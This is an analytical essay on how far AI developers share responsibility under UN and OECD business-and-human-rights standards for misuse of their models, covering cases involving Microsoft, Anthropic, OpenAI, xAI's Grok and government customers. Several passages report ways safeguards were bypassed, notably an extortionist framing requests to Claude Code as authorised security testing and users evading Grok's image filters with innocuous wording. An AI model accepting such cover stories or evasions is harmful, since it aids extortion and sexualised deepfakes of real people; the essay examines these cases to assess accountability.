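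A more useful approach is to treat account security as the company's own activity and ask whether its failures contributed to the harm. The OECD's AI guidance lists cybersecurity among its recommended measures. If someone suddenly uses a small accountancy firm's stolen API key to generate thousands of images, a provider that doesn't notice has made the thief's work much easier. Microsoft's description of events suggests a lesser role, since the group had to deliberately bypass its safeguards, and Microsoft revoked keys and went to court. The period after July matters most, because by then Microsoft knew the method and needed to find other stolen keys without waiting for them to appear on a message board.

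OpenAI was even further removed from the misuse. It had developed the underlying models, but the thieves had stolen from customers of Microsoft, which hosted the models. OpenAI could press Microsoft to tighten access, but it probably had little direct control over the customers' accounts.

### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money for not publishing it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. The criminal's standing instructions to the agent described the work as authorised security testing. Claude helped with the intrusions,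 decided which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to suggest what they could pay.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, began building an automated screening tool for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with the authorities. It does not say when it made the discovery or whether its systems had flagged the accounts earlier.

The first argument for contribution is that Claude's help was surely substantial, since Anthropic itself concludes that a single operator could achieve what would otherwise take a whole criminal team. The agent also worked against many targets over several weeks, and Anthropic's hosted model handled the requests. Only an unverified claim about authorisation separated this from legitimate work.

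But real security testers ask for much the same help and truthfully make the same claim. Anthropic had no known warning about this customer, had some safeguards, and acted once it found out. On the published facts, Anthropic was linked to the extortion but did not contribute to it. If the company ignored an alert from the first week, that conclusion would change for the later victims.

A developer would have less of an excuse the next time someone used this cover story. One of the OECD's examples of foreseeable harm is a system whose competitors have already had numerous reports of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, detected that September, whose operators had also posed as security testers. A developer whose agent still accepts that claim without further checks will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. It could ask testers to prove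 their identity before unlocking the riskiest functions.

Anthropic's August report also describes a criminal who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't have made the software work without Claude, which is strong evidence from the developer itself that its help was substantial. But in the UN human rights office's view, even essential help from a useful service does not count as contribution if the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The first known advertisement for the ransomware dates from January 2025, so it matters when Claude's help began and whether Anthropic could reasonably have spotted it earlier.

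Other misusers rely much less on a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) finds that these misusers typically combine AI with more traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Developers could help complainants and NCPs by reporting how much difference their models made, as Anthropic did for the ransomware seller.

### ChatGPT and the surveillance tool that ran on another model

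OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool and correct its code. The tool supposedly scanned social media for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, then passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

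OpenAI banned the accounts. It saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed it. The model mentioned most often in the code was Llama, which Meta offers for download.

In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described more bans. One user had asked for help with a plan to scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Neither used OpenAI's models to do the monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency had used the tools, and thought the activity looked like individual use of ChatGPT rather than large-scale official adoption.

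The Uyghur proposal stated its purpose openly, so OpenAI did not have to infer it from a pattern of innocent-looking requests. If an employee had read the proposal and let the user continue, any later help would be much closer to contribution.

The help OpenAI actually gave probably does not amount to contributing to harm. Writing a proposal is a minor service that many people could provide, and the OECD excludes minor contributions. Debugging is harder to dismiss as minor, because a few corrections can make a broken program work. If police used the February tool to find protesters, OpenAI's claim to have been only linked to the harm would depend on how quickly it had noticed what the code was for. OpenAI has reported what it found and did, but not how long the accounts had been active.

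There may also have been no actual harm, since the surveillance system may never have been built. The standards still apply because they also cover potential harm, and the right response to that is to prevent it. OpenAI did what it could by closing the accounts.

In the February case, OpenAI saw the warning signs, but the surveillance apparently depended on Meta's model. Meta would therefore be more closely connected to any eventual harm than OpenAI, even though it lacked OpenAI's view of what the users were doing. OpenAI acknowledged that assessing the impact would require information from others, including whoever operated the open models. Developers could reduce this information gap by telling each other when they find another developer's model in a harmful project.

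### When the model is a download

Even if OpenAI had warned Meta, Meta could have done little, because a developer can't see or stop what people do with a model they have downloaded. Safety improvements in the next version don't change the copies people already have.

It is unclear whether a download creates a business relationship. A company that accepts a licence has an agreement with the developer, which seems enough. A police unit that gets a copy from an unofficial website has no agreement, but it uses the developer's product, so it arguably counts as an entity directly linked to that product. Including such users would bring more harm within the standards but may achieve little, because a duty to use leverage requires little of a developer that has none.

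This does not exempt open models, because the developer chose to publish the weights. It matters whether the developer tested for misuse already reported with similar models, and whether it could have begun with hosted access and published the weights later. The OECD describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open, each with its own risks and trade-offs. If the developer ignored a serious and predictable danger, it may have contributed to later harm even if it never learned who misused the model.

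This argument has limits. BSR points out that developers may not know at the model stage how others will use their work, which makes targeted precautions difficult. Open weights also let researchers inspect a model and let small organisations run one without sending private data to a large company. A developer that considered these benefits, tested the model and found no serious added risk should not count as a contributor simply because a security service later downloaded the model.

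After releasing a model, a developer may still have some leverage through other companies. It can ask websites that distribute the model to remove versions altered for abuse, and it can refuse to give technical support to a customer that misuses its copy. It can also delay its next release until it has dealt with the problem. These steps cannot stop someone who already has a working copy, but they might prevent others from getting one.

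### Sexualised images made with Grok

The best documented case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out the facts. In spring 2025 xAI began letting people on the social network X create and edit images by tagging Grok's account in a public thread. On 23 and 24 December it added a button for editing pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Users were soon making sexualised images of real women and children.

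Both companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December and started responding that day. On 8 January xAI stopped Grok's public account from producing such images and limited image generation there to paying subscribers. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. That averages roughly 270,000 more images for each day of delay. The commissioner's office took no position on the exact number.

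The companies prohibited such images, filtered requests and outputs, and compared material with databases of known child abuse images, but users got around the filters with harmless-sounding words. In its privacy assessment, xAI had recognised that people could use a model for sexual exploitation, but rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It did not separately assess the public account, where Grok's answers went straight into threads that others could read.

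Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports under EU platform law had not assessed Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as low-risk. She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

There is a strong case that the companies contributed to the abuse from the start, not just from 28 December. A tool that edits strangers' photographs on request and preserves their faces has obvious potential for this kind of abuse. The OECD's AI guidance uses sexually explicit images made for harassment and blackmail as an example of especially grave harm. The companies should therefore have tested the new button much more thoroughly before offering it to everyone. Their slow response made their position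 worse, because by then they knew what was happening. The commissioner's office considered a delay of more than ten days too long.

The companies told the office that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The office ruled that this did not excuse the companies from their privacy duties, because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Users who asked for the images share the blame. But the OECD says each company should do its part without shifting its responsibility to others, and a similar principle makes sense when the other party is a user.

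Under the OECD Guidelines, X and xAI probably could not argue that they were merely linked to the harm, because most of the users were private individuals. The companies either contributed to the harm or had no recognised involvement, and the second position is very hard to defend on these facts. Under BSR's broader view of users, the companies could argue that they were only linked to the harm, but the weak safeguards still point to contribution.

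For images on the public account, contribution describes xAI's role better than causation, because a user first had to ask for a picture of a particular person. One could still argue that xAI *caused* the harm, since its system made the images and its own account published them. The people in the pictures would have a claim to remedy under either category.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied Canadian privacy law rather than these categories. It found that the companies had broken that law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies disagreed and declined the office's recommendation to suspend the image tool, but they committed to independent audits and regular monitoring. In a statement about the case, the office called for privacy law to include fines and powers to order companies to comply.

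Courts may go further. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states argue that Musk's companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). They also allege that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). Promoting such a mode could count as incentivising harm if it encouraged people to undress strangers in images, but offering adults fictional sexual images would not be enough.

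xAI has sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The suit might deter other users, but winning it would not show that xAI's safeguards were adequate. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is seeking an order for permanent safeguards, which would help potential victims more directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In the standards' terms, that would be a guarantee of non-repetition, one of the recognised forms of remedy.

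### One hundred misusers among 200,000 customers

Grok's images were public, so outsiders could alert the companies. Outsiders can't see most misuse through an API, so the developer has to find it. Suppose a developer has 200,000 API customers, 100 of whom misuse its model. Its monitoring system flags 2,000 customers, including 80 of the 100 misusers. The other 1,920 flagged customers have done nothing wrong, and the system has missed 20 misusers among the 198,000 customers it did not flag.

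A flagged customer has a 4% chance of being a misuser, 80 times the 0.05% chance for customers in general. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the customer is harming people. If the developer suspended all 2,000 flagged accounts at once, it would cut off 24 innocent customers for every misuser. The developer *should have known* about the 80 misusers once it had had a reasonable time to review the flagged accounts.

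If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 2,000 flags takes 1,000 hours. Twenty-five full-time reviewers could finish in a week, while five would need five weeks, so a 30-day delay is partly the result of the developer's staffing decisions. The developer can also start with the most serious cases. If 200 of the flags suggest extortion or the tracking of dissidents, five reviewers could check those in half a week.

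Now suppose the system raises all the flags on the same day, and each of the 80 misusers harms one new person every day. Over 30 days, they harm 2,400 people. If three days would have been enough for review, they harmed 240 people before the developer should have known and 2,160 afterwards. Assuming its safeguards were otherwise sound, the developer was only linked to the first group's harm, but it arguably contributed to the second group's because it left the flags unread. The second group would then have a claim to remedy from the developer.

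Neither standard sets a deadline, so the line between the two groups could move. If ten days were reasonable, the groups would number 800 and 1,600. The right period also depends on severity. Ten days might be acceptable for suspected spam, but not for an agent that appears to be breaking into a hospital. In urgent cases, the developer could block only the dangerous function while it investigates.

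The 30-day review delay doesn't affect the 20 missed misusers, because the monitoring never flagged them. At the same rate, they harm 600 people in that time. Whether the developer should have known depends on how good its monitoring should reasonably be. If the 20 used a method that other developers had described a year earlier, the developer should have been looking for it. If they disguised their requests so well that a competent system would miss them, the developer was at most linked to the harm.

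Catching more misusers requires reviewing more accounts. For example, a more sensitive setting might flag 20,000 accounts and catch 95 of the 100 misusers. The additional 18,000 reviews would take 9,000 more hours and find 15 more misusers, one for every 1,200 reviews, compared with one for every 25 before. That seems excessive for petty fraud but could be justified for surveillance that leads to torture. The developer could use the sensitive setting only for the most serious kinds of misuse.

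A developer may learn from testing that its system misses about a fifth of misusers, without learning who they are. This general knowledge does not make the developer responsible for everything those people do, but it is a reason to improve its safeguards for everyone. If the developer sees the same weakness in every test and does not fix it, it may be contributing to harm.

### Changing one fact at a time

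One of the 20 is a debt-collection firm that uses the model to write threats to debtors' families. The developer sold the firm ordinary API access, has decent safeguards and has received no complaints. The developer is linked to the threats and should act when it learns of them.

First, suppose an NGO sends the developer copies of the threats and names the firm. The developer has a specific warning and can check it against the account's records. If it does nothing for a month, it is probably contributing to the threats the firm sends after the first few days. It remains only linked to the earlier threats. A general warning that debt collectors are using AI this way would not identify the firm, but the developer should still search for the pattern.

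The case would be different if there were no NGO but the developer's engineers had built the firm a tool that finds debtors' relatives and adjusts the tone of messages to frighten them. The developer would then be contributing from the first threat, because it shaped the product for the abuse and its staff knew what they were building. Engineering unrelated to the threats, such as help with invoices, would matter much less, unless the engineers saw the messages while doing the work.

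A bad record has a less certain effect. Suppose a regulator had fined the firm two years earlier for threatening people, but the developer sold it only the standard model. In its example of the union-busting employer, the OECD considered the buyer's history together with a product whose intended use was already risky. Here there is only the history, which would not establish contribution by itself but should have prompted the developer to ask questions, set conditions and watch the account more closely. The OECD suggests court cases and reports from regulators as sources of information about risk. Software could check all 200,000 customers' names against public lists of penalties.

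Finally, suppose the firm has a clean record, but the developer had recently relaxed its filter for threatening language because customers complained about false alarms. Flags fall from 2,000 to 500, and the system now catches only 40 of the 100 misusers, so 60 go unnoticed instead of 20. A developer that measures only accuracy would see an improvement, because the share of flags that are correct has doubled to 8%. If the old filter would have caught the debt collector, the developer can't use the absence of a flag as an excuse. It probably contributed, particularly if it never checked what the change would let through. A developer that replaced the filter with another protection of similar strength would have a much better defence.

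### Does a duty to know mean watching everyone?

All these answers depend on the developer monitoring its customers. In the example, software examines the requests of 199,900 innocent customers, and employees may read the work of 1,920 of them. Some of those 1,920 are likely to be journalists investigating spyware or charities helping abuse victims, because their requests resemble the misuse the software is meant to detect. A rule meant to protect people's rights could therefore expose the private work of these journalists and charities.

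OpenAI's February report shows how much a developer can learn about its users. Besides the surveillance code, OpenAI found what appeared to be a user's end-of-year performance review. It connected the accounts to China partly because they used Chinese and were active during Chinese business hours. Those signals can support other evidence, but they fit millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so using them alone to decide whose work to read would be discriminatory.

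One reply is that good design reduces the need for monitoring. If a system refuses to undress a stranger in a photograph, the developer doesn't need to record who asked. The Canadian commissioner's office concluded that robust safeguards at the outset would likely have prevented the harmful images, at comparable cost. This approach works best for requests that are nearly always abusive, and less well for extortion or surveillance, where each request may look harmless and only the pattern reveals the purpose.

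The same office recommended that X and xAI regularly monitor, "in a privacy protective manner", for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards. So a privacy regulator did not think privacy ruled out all monitoring. But the recommendation concerns only one kind of image, produced by the companies' own system, and does not support reading every conversation in case it reveals misuse.

Software could scan text for a limited set of serious harms, and employees could read only what they need to assess a flag. The developer could record who reads customers' data and delete most of that data quickly. It could monitor private conversations more cautiously than the thousands of automated requests a business might send. Under the "should have known" test, a developer that looked carefully within these limits would not be at fault for missing misuse that only unrestricted reading could reveal.

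Some customers, such as hospitals, may need the developer to keep no records. The developer could then examine the customer more closely before the sale and require it to monitor its own users. This would be a poor arrangement for a customer with a history of abuse, since the developer would have good reason to distrust that customer's monitoring.

Short retention can also harm victims, who could be unable to seek remedy if the developer deletes what may be the only proof of what a misuser did. But keeping everyone's records longer intrudes on innocent users, and a large archive might attract a government looking for a journalist's sources. Keeping records longer only for accounts with confirmed misuse or a credible complaint would limit both problems, though it would not help victims who discover the harm after the developer has deleted the data.

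Users who are wrongly flagged for misuse also need protection. The OECD recommends giving users ways to report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. A journalist who loses access while investigating spyware should be able to explain the work to a human reviewer and get the account back without having to reveal a confidential source.

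## Governments as customers

The UN and OECD standards expect the same of a company whether its customer is a state or a private business. But they assume that the company can find out something about its customer's conduct and has some means of changing it, and a company that sells to governments can't rely on either. A developer that suspects a debt collector of misuse, for example, can suspend the account and ask for an explanation. If it asks an intelligence agency for one, the agency can reply that the answer is secret, that its conduct is legal, or that the developer will lose far more than one contract if it keeps asking.

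### Secrecy, legality and retaliation

Governments can hide misuse better than other customers can. They may run a model on a closed network, classify the project it serves, or forbid the developer's security-cleared employees to tell their own managers what they have seen. The developer can still learn what kind of agency it is selling to, what others have reported about it, and which laws restrain it. For example, a company that supplies a signals intelligence unit can know without a leaked document that the unit intercepts communications. Secrecy is therefore a better defence against the charge that a company knew of an abuse than against the charge that it should have known.

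Unlike a fraudster, a government can also make its own conduct lawful. A short box in the OECD's 2026 AI guidance covers countries whose laws contradict international standards. The OECD advises developers to state their commitment to human rights clearly and widely, and to negotiate over it before deployment if possible. If the law changes later, developers should encourage the government to respect its human rights obligations, particularly where their own operations are involved. They should also avoid contributing to the unjust criminalisation of human rights defenders.

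The OECD's box gives little help to a developer whose government orders it to supply a model, but Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles addresses that situation more directly. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law, but where it conflicts with human rights they should look for ways to honour those rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to show what they tried. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate, which in practice means that the lawyers who check a sale for bribery or sanctions problems should also check whether it could contribute to abuses such as torture.

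Retaliation is the hardest of the three to plan for. A government that dislikes a developer's conditions can buy from someone else, as a retailer could, but it can also withdraw licences, frighten away the developer's other customers, or detain its local staff. Neither standard specifies how much of this risk a company must be willing to accept.

### Heightened due diligence in conflict areas

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts that promotes the Guiding Principles, told the UN General Assembly in 2020 that companies need "heightened" due diligence in areas affected by conflict. Ordinary due diligence covers a company's effects on people's rights. Heightened due diligence also covers its effects on the conflict, because a business working among armed parties influences the conflict even if it means to stay neutral. The company should find out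 who is fighting and why, how its product might help one side, and what that side tends to do to civilians. It should repeat this assessment as the fighting changes. It should also respect international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

The extra analysis can change how a developer assesses an ordinary service. Machine translation for a defence ministry is unremarkable in peacetime, but in an occupied territory it may turn thousands of intercepted phone calls into searchable text for intelligence officers. A developer doing heightened due diligence would ask which unit wants the translation, whose speech it will process, and what happens to the people named in the results. If the ministry won't answer, the developer could offer the service only to hospitals and emergency responders.

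This kind of due diligence does not rule out sales to armed forces, which have lawful work to do, including protecting civilians. Companies can apparently review requests even when a war starts suddenly. Microsoft says that in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others, though outsiders can't check how well it chose.

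### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplies Israel's Ministry of Defense with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. In early 2025, employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using this technology to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. That May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to target or harm people in the conflict, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

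Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which ran on other companies' systems. Its finding of no evidence therefore covered only the part of the ministry's work that it could observe.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on a separate, specially secured area of Azure. Microsoft told The Guardian that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians.

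Nine days later Microsoft brought in the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September it announced that the lawyers had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions and services but otherwise continued the relationship. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms.

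Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the factual findings unchanged. The company is changing how it reviews national security work before signing contracts, and will review its policies periodically as a project or conflict develops. It is giving employees more guidance, and they can now report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. It is also re-examining how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. These clearances matter because an engineer may know what headquarters needs to find out but be forbidden to share it.

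### What the investigation did not examine

Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the ministry's files. They used only Microsoft's own business data, because Microsoft treats customer privacy as a principle. The principle is a good one, since hospitals and newspapers could hardly trust a cloud company that opened a customer's files after any accusation. But it meant the investigation could not establish whose calls the unit had stored, how many there were, or whether soldiers had detained or killed anyone because of them.

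Other omissions have less to do with privacy. Microsoft describes the relationship as a standard commercial one and does not mention the reported custom engineering. It does not say what its engineers and managers knew about Unit 8200's plans, or when they knew it. It explains at length that its human rights programme follows the UN Guiding Principles, but does not discuss remedy for the people whose calls were recorded.

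No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former employees, welcomed the September shutdown but objected that it left most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military in place. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of the recordings, some of which had been stored in the EU. The Center for Constitutional Rights and other legal groups sent the company a notice that it could be liable for aiding Israeli abuses. As in other cases about accomplices, courts would ask what the company knew and what it intended.

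### Which category Microsoft was in

| Date | What had changed | Microsoft's most likely position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | General allegations, and two reviews that found nothing | Linked to any harm, unless its engineers knew what they were building |
| August 2025 | A specific and detailed allegation | Linked, with a duty to act quickly |
| September 2025 | Evidence from its own records, then a partial shutdown | No longer supplying the disabled services, but possibly a contributor to earlier harm |
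| June 2026 | New controls | The same for past harm, with less excuse for any repetition |

The reported engineering matters most to the first row. Building a secure area for an agency known for interception looks like the customising that the UN's B-Tech project counts towards contribution. But a health ministry would want much the same protection for medical records, so the security features did not by themselves make surveillance easier. They matter mainly as evidence of what Microsoft knew. Microsoft was probably contributing from the beginning if its engineers learned that the unit planned to store a population's phone calls, but the case for contribution is much weaker if they thought they were protecting ordinary classified files.

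Microsoft changed its mind in September because of evidence from its own business data, at least some of which must have existed in May. The first reviewers were not necessarily careless, because a storage bill does not show that the files are phone calls, and The Guardian told Microsoft where to look. But heightened due diligence would have meant asking early on why an intelligence unit at war needed so much storage in the Netherlands, which Microsoft could have done without opening any files.

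Fifty days passed between The Guardian's report and the shutdown. Microsoft needed time to check the claims, since cutting off the wrong service could have weakened Israel's defences against cyberattacks. But it disabled only particular subscriptions, so perhaps it could have frozen those sooner. If so, people whose calls the unit recorded in September have a stronger claim against Microsoft than people whose calls it recorded in July, for the same reason that a developer is responsible for harm done while it leaves a warning unread.

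So Microsoft was at least linked to the surveillance, and its investigation left open whether it had contributed. If it had, it would owe a remedy to the people recorded. The shutdown ended Microsoft's part in the storage but may not have ended the surveillance, because press reports at the time indicated that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

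American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used a version named Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In July 2025, Anthropic won its own agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million over two years.

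The terms for this work were looser than the public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the two prohibitions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

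In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, a new department-wide platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

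Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Amodei offered throughout to help the department move to another supplier.

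### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and denied the company a fair process. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here".

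The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains and went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

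The majority's reasoning, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), weakens the position of any developer that wants to restrict a government customer. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the judges held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department could not use an old one indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

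Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in the most recent accounts, from November. Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force, and the department could keep Claude out of its systems.

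The courts disagreed about why the government had punished Anthropic, but the OECD recommends both kinds of conduct they identified. Judge Lin thought the reason was Anthropic's public criticism, and the OECD's list of ways to use leverage includes speaking out and engaging with policymakers. The D.C. Circuit thought the reason was a contract term, and the list also includes contract terms.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

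OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the department's wording on lawful use but says the agreement also contains the three red lines it later described to Amnesty International. On paper, these go slightly further than Anthropic's two because they also cover high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater". The remark deserves some caution because he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company.

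The companies' terms may differ mainly in who decides whether a use crosses a red line. If a red line prohibits only what the law already prohibits, the government's lawyers will largely decide what it means. If it is a separate promise, the developer can object to a legal use. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones from a data broker and asks a model to work out who attended a protest. A developer whose terms separately ban mass surveillance has grounds to object, but one whose ban follows the law may have none.

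Google had already removed from its AI principles, in February 2025, a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms, and its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil that December. Hegseth's order covers every AI contract the department signs, so Google has presumably accepted the same language on lawful use. Any difference between Google's position and OpenAI's would depend on what separate restrictions Google obtained, if any, and how far it could enforce them.

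Accepting "any lawful use" does not make a developer a contributor to whatever harm follows. The developer still has to look at who the user is, what the model is for and what safeguards remain. But it has given up a contractual source of leverage in advance, so it should rely more on others, such as testing, training the model to refuse certain requests, and independent oversight within the government. It can't rely on the EU's AI Act to make up for the lost leverage, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

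Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines on mass surveillance share a serious weakness, because Anthropic's protects Americans and OpenAI's applies only domestically. Human rights belong to everyone, so the UN standard gives no reason to protect a resident of Chicago but not one of Gaza or Bamako. Microsoft's terms are better here, since they prohibit mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. Without that wording, Microsoft would have had much weaker grounds for cutting off Unit 8200.

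### When the customer can punish leverage

A company that uses its leverage over a government may lose more than that customer, though the usual advice on leverage assumes otherwise. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. The company told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. Anthropic made this estimate in a lawsuit where it had reason to stress the damage, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a military agency.

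A developer that decided only by comparing those figures would never restrict a powerful government. Competitors who watched the dispute have presumably made the same comparison. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

When Microsoft cut off part of its service to Israel's defence ministry, the ministry apparently just looked for another supplier. Israel had little power over Microsoft's business elsewhere. A developer probably has most to fear from its home government, which regulates it, buys from it and can influence its other customers. For the leading Western developers, that is usually the United States.

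Even so, the Pentagon's power had limits. In April, while the designation was still in litigation, White House officials were discussing with Amodei working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A government that wants the best model has some reason not to destroy the company that makes it, but smaller developers with ordinary models lack that protection.

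A government's threat of retaliation does not change whether a developer caused, contributed to or was linked to an abuse. It does affect how much the developer can reasonably achieve, and so what a fair observer should expect of it. For example, a developer may be able to refuse to renew a contract even if it cannot demand changes partway through. If a government legally compels a developer to supply a model, it would be harsh to treat the developer like a willing seller, provided that it challenged the order, kept whatever safeguards it could, and told the public as much as the law allowed.

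A developer can reduce the danger by agreeing with the ministry in advance how either side may end the contract and how long the handover will take. This makes it harder for the ministry to portray a later refusal as sabotage. Several developers holding to the same restriction would also be harder to punish than one, although competition law limits how far they could coordinate. Hegseth's strongest leverage in February was that he had other suppliers who, he said, had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

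### Does an intermediary weaken the link?

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about the role its technology had played. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, cited an executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason to doubt the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's performance. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

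If the operation violated someone's rights and Claude played a part, Anthropic would be at least linked to the violation under the UN and OECD standards, even with Palantir between it and the department.

The intermediary has more effect on what the developer can learn and do. Anthropic's usage terms bound its platform partners, so Anthropic had to approach the department partly through them. But Anthropic could not have seen the department's prompts even without Palantir, so Palantir was not the main obstacle.

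Asking a contractor how the final customer uses a product is among the most basic steps in due diligence, but the government treated it as a sign of disloyalty. A developer could make such questions look less like interference by writing them into the contract as routine. For example, the contractor could report the general types of use to the developer every three months and send any classified details to a government inspector. The developer would learn less than it wanted, but it would be hard to accuse it of interrupting an operation.

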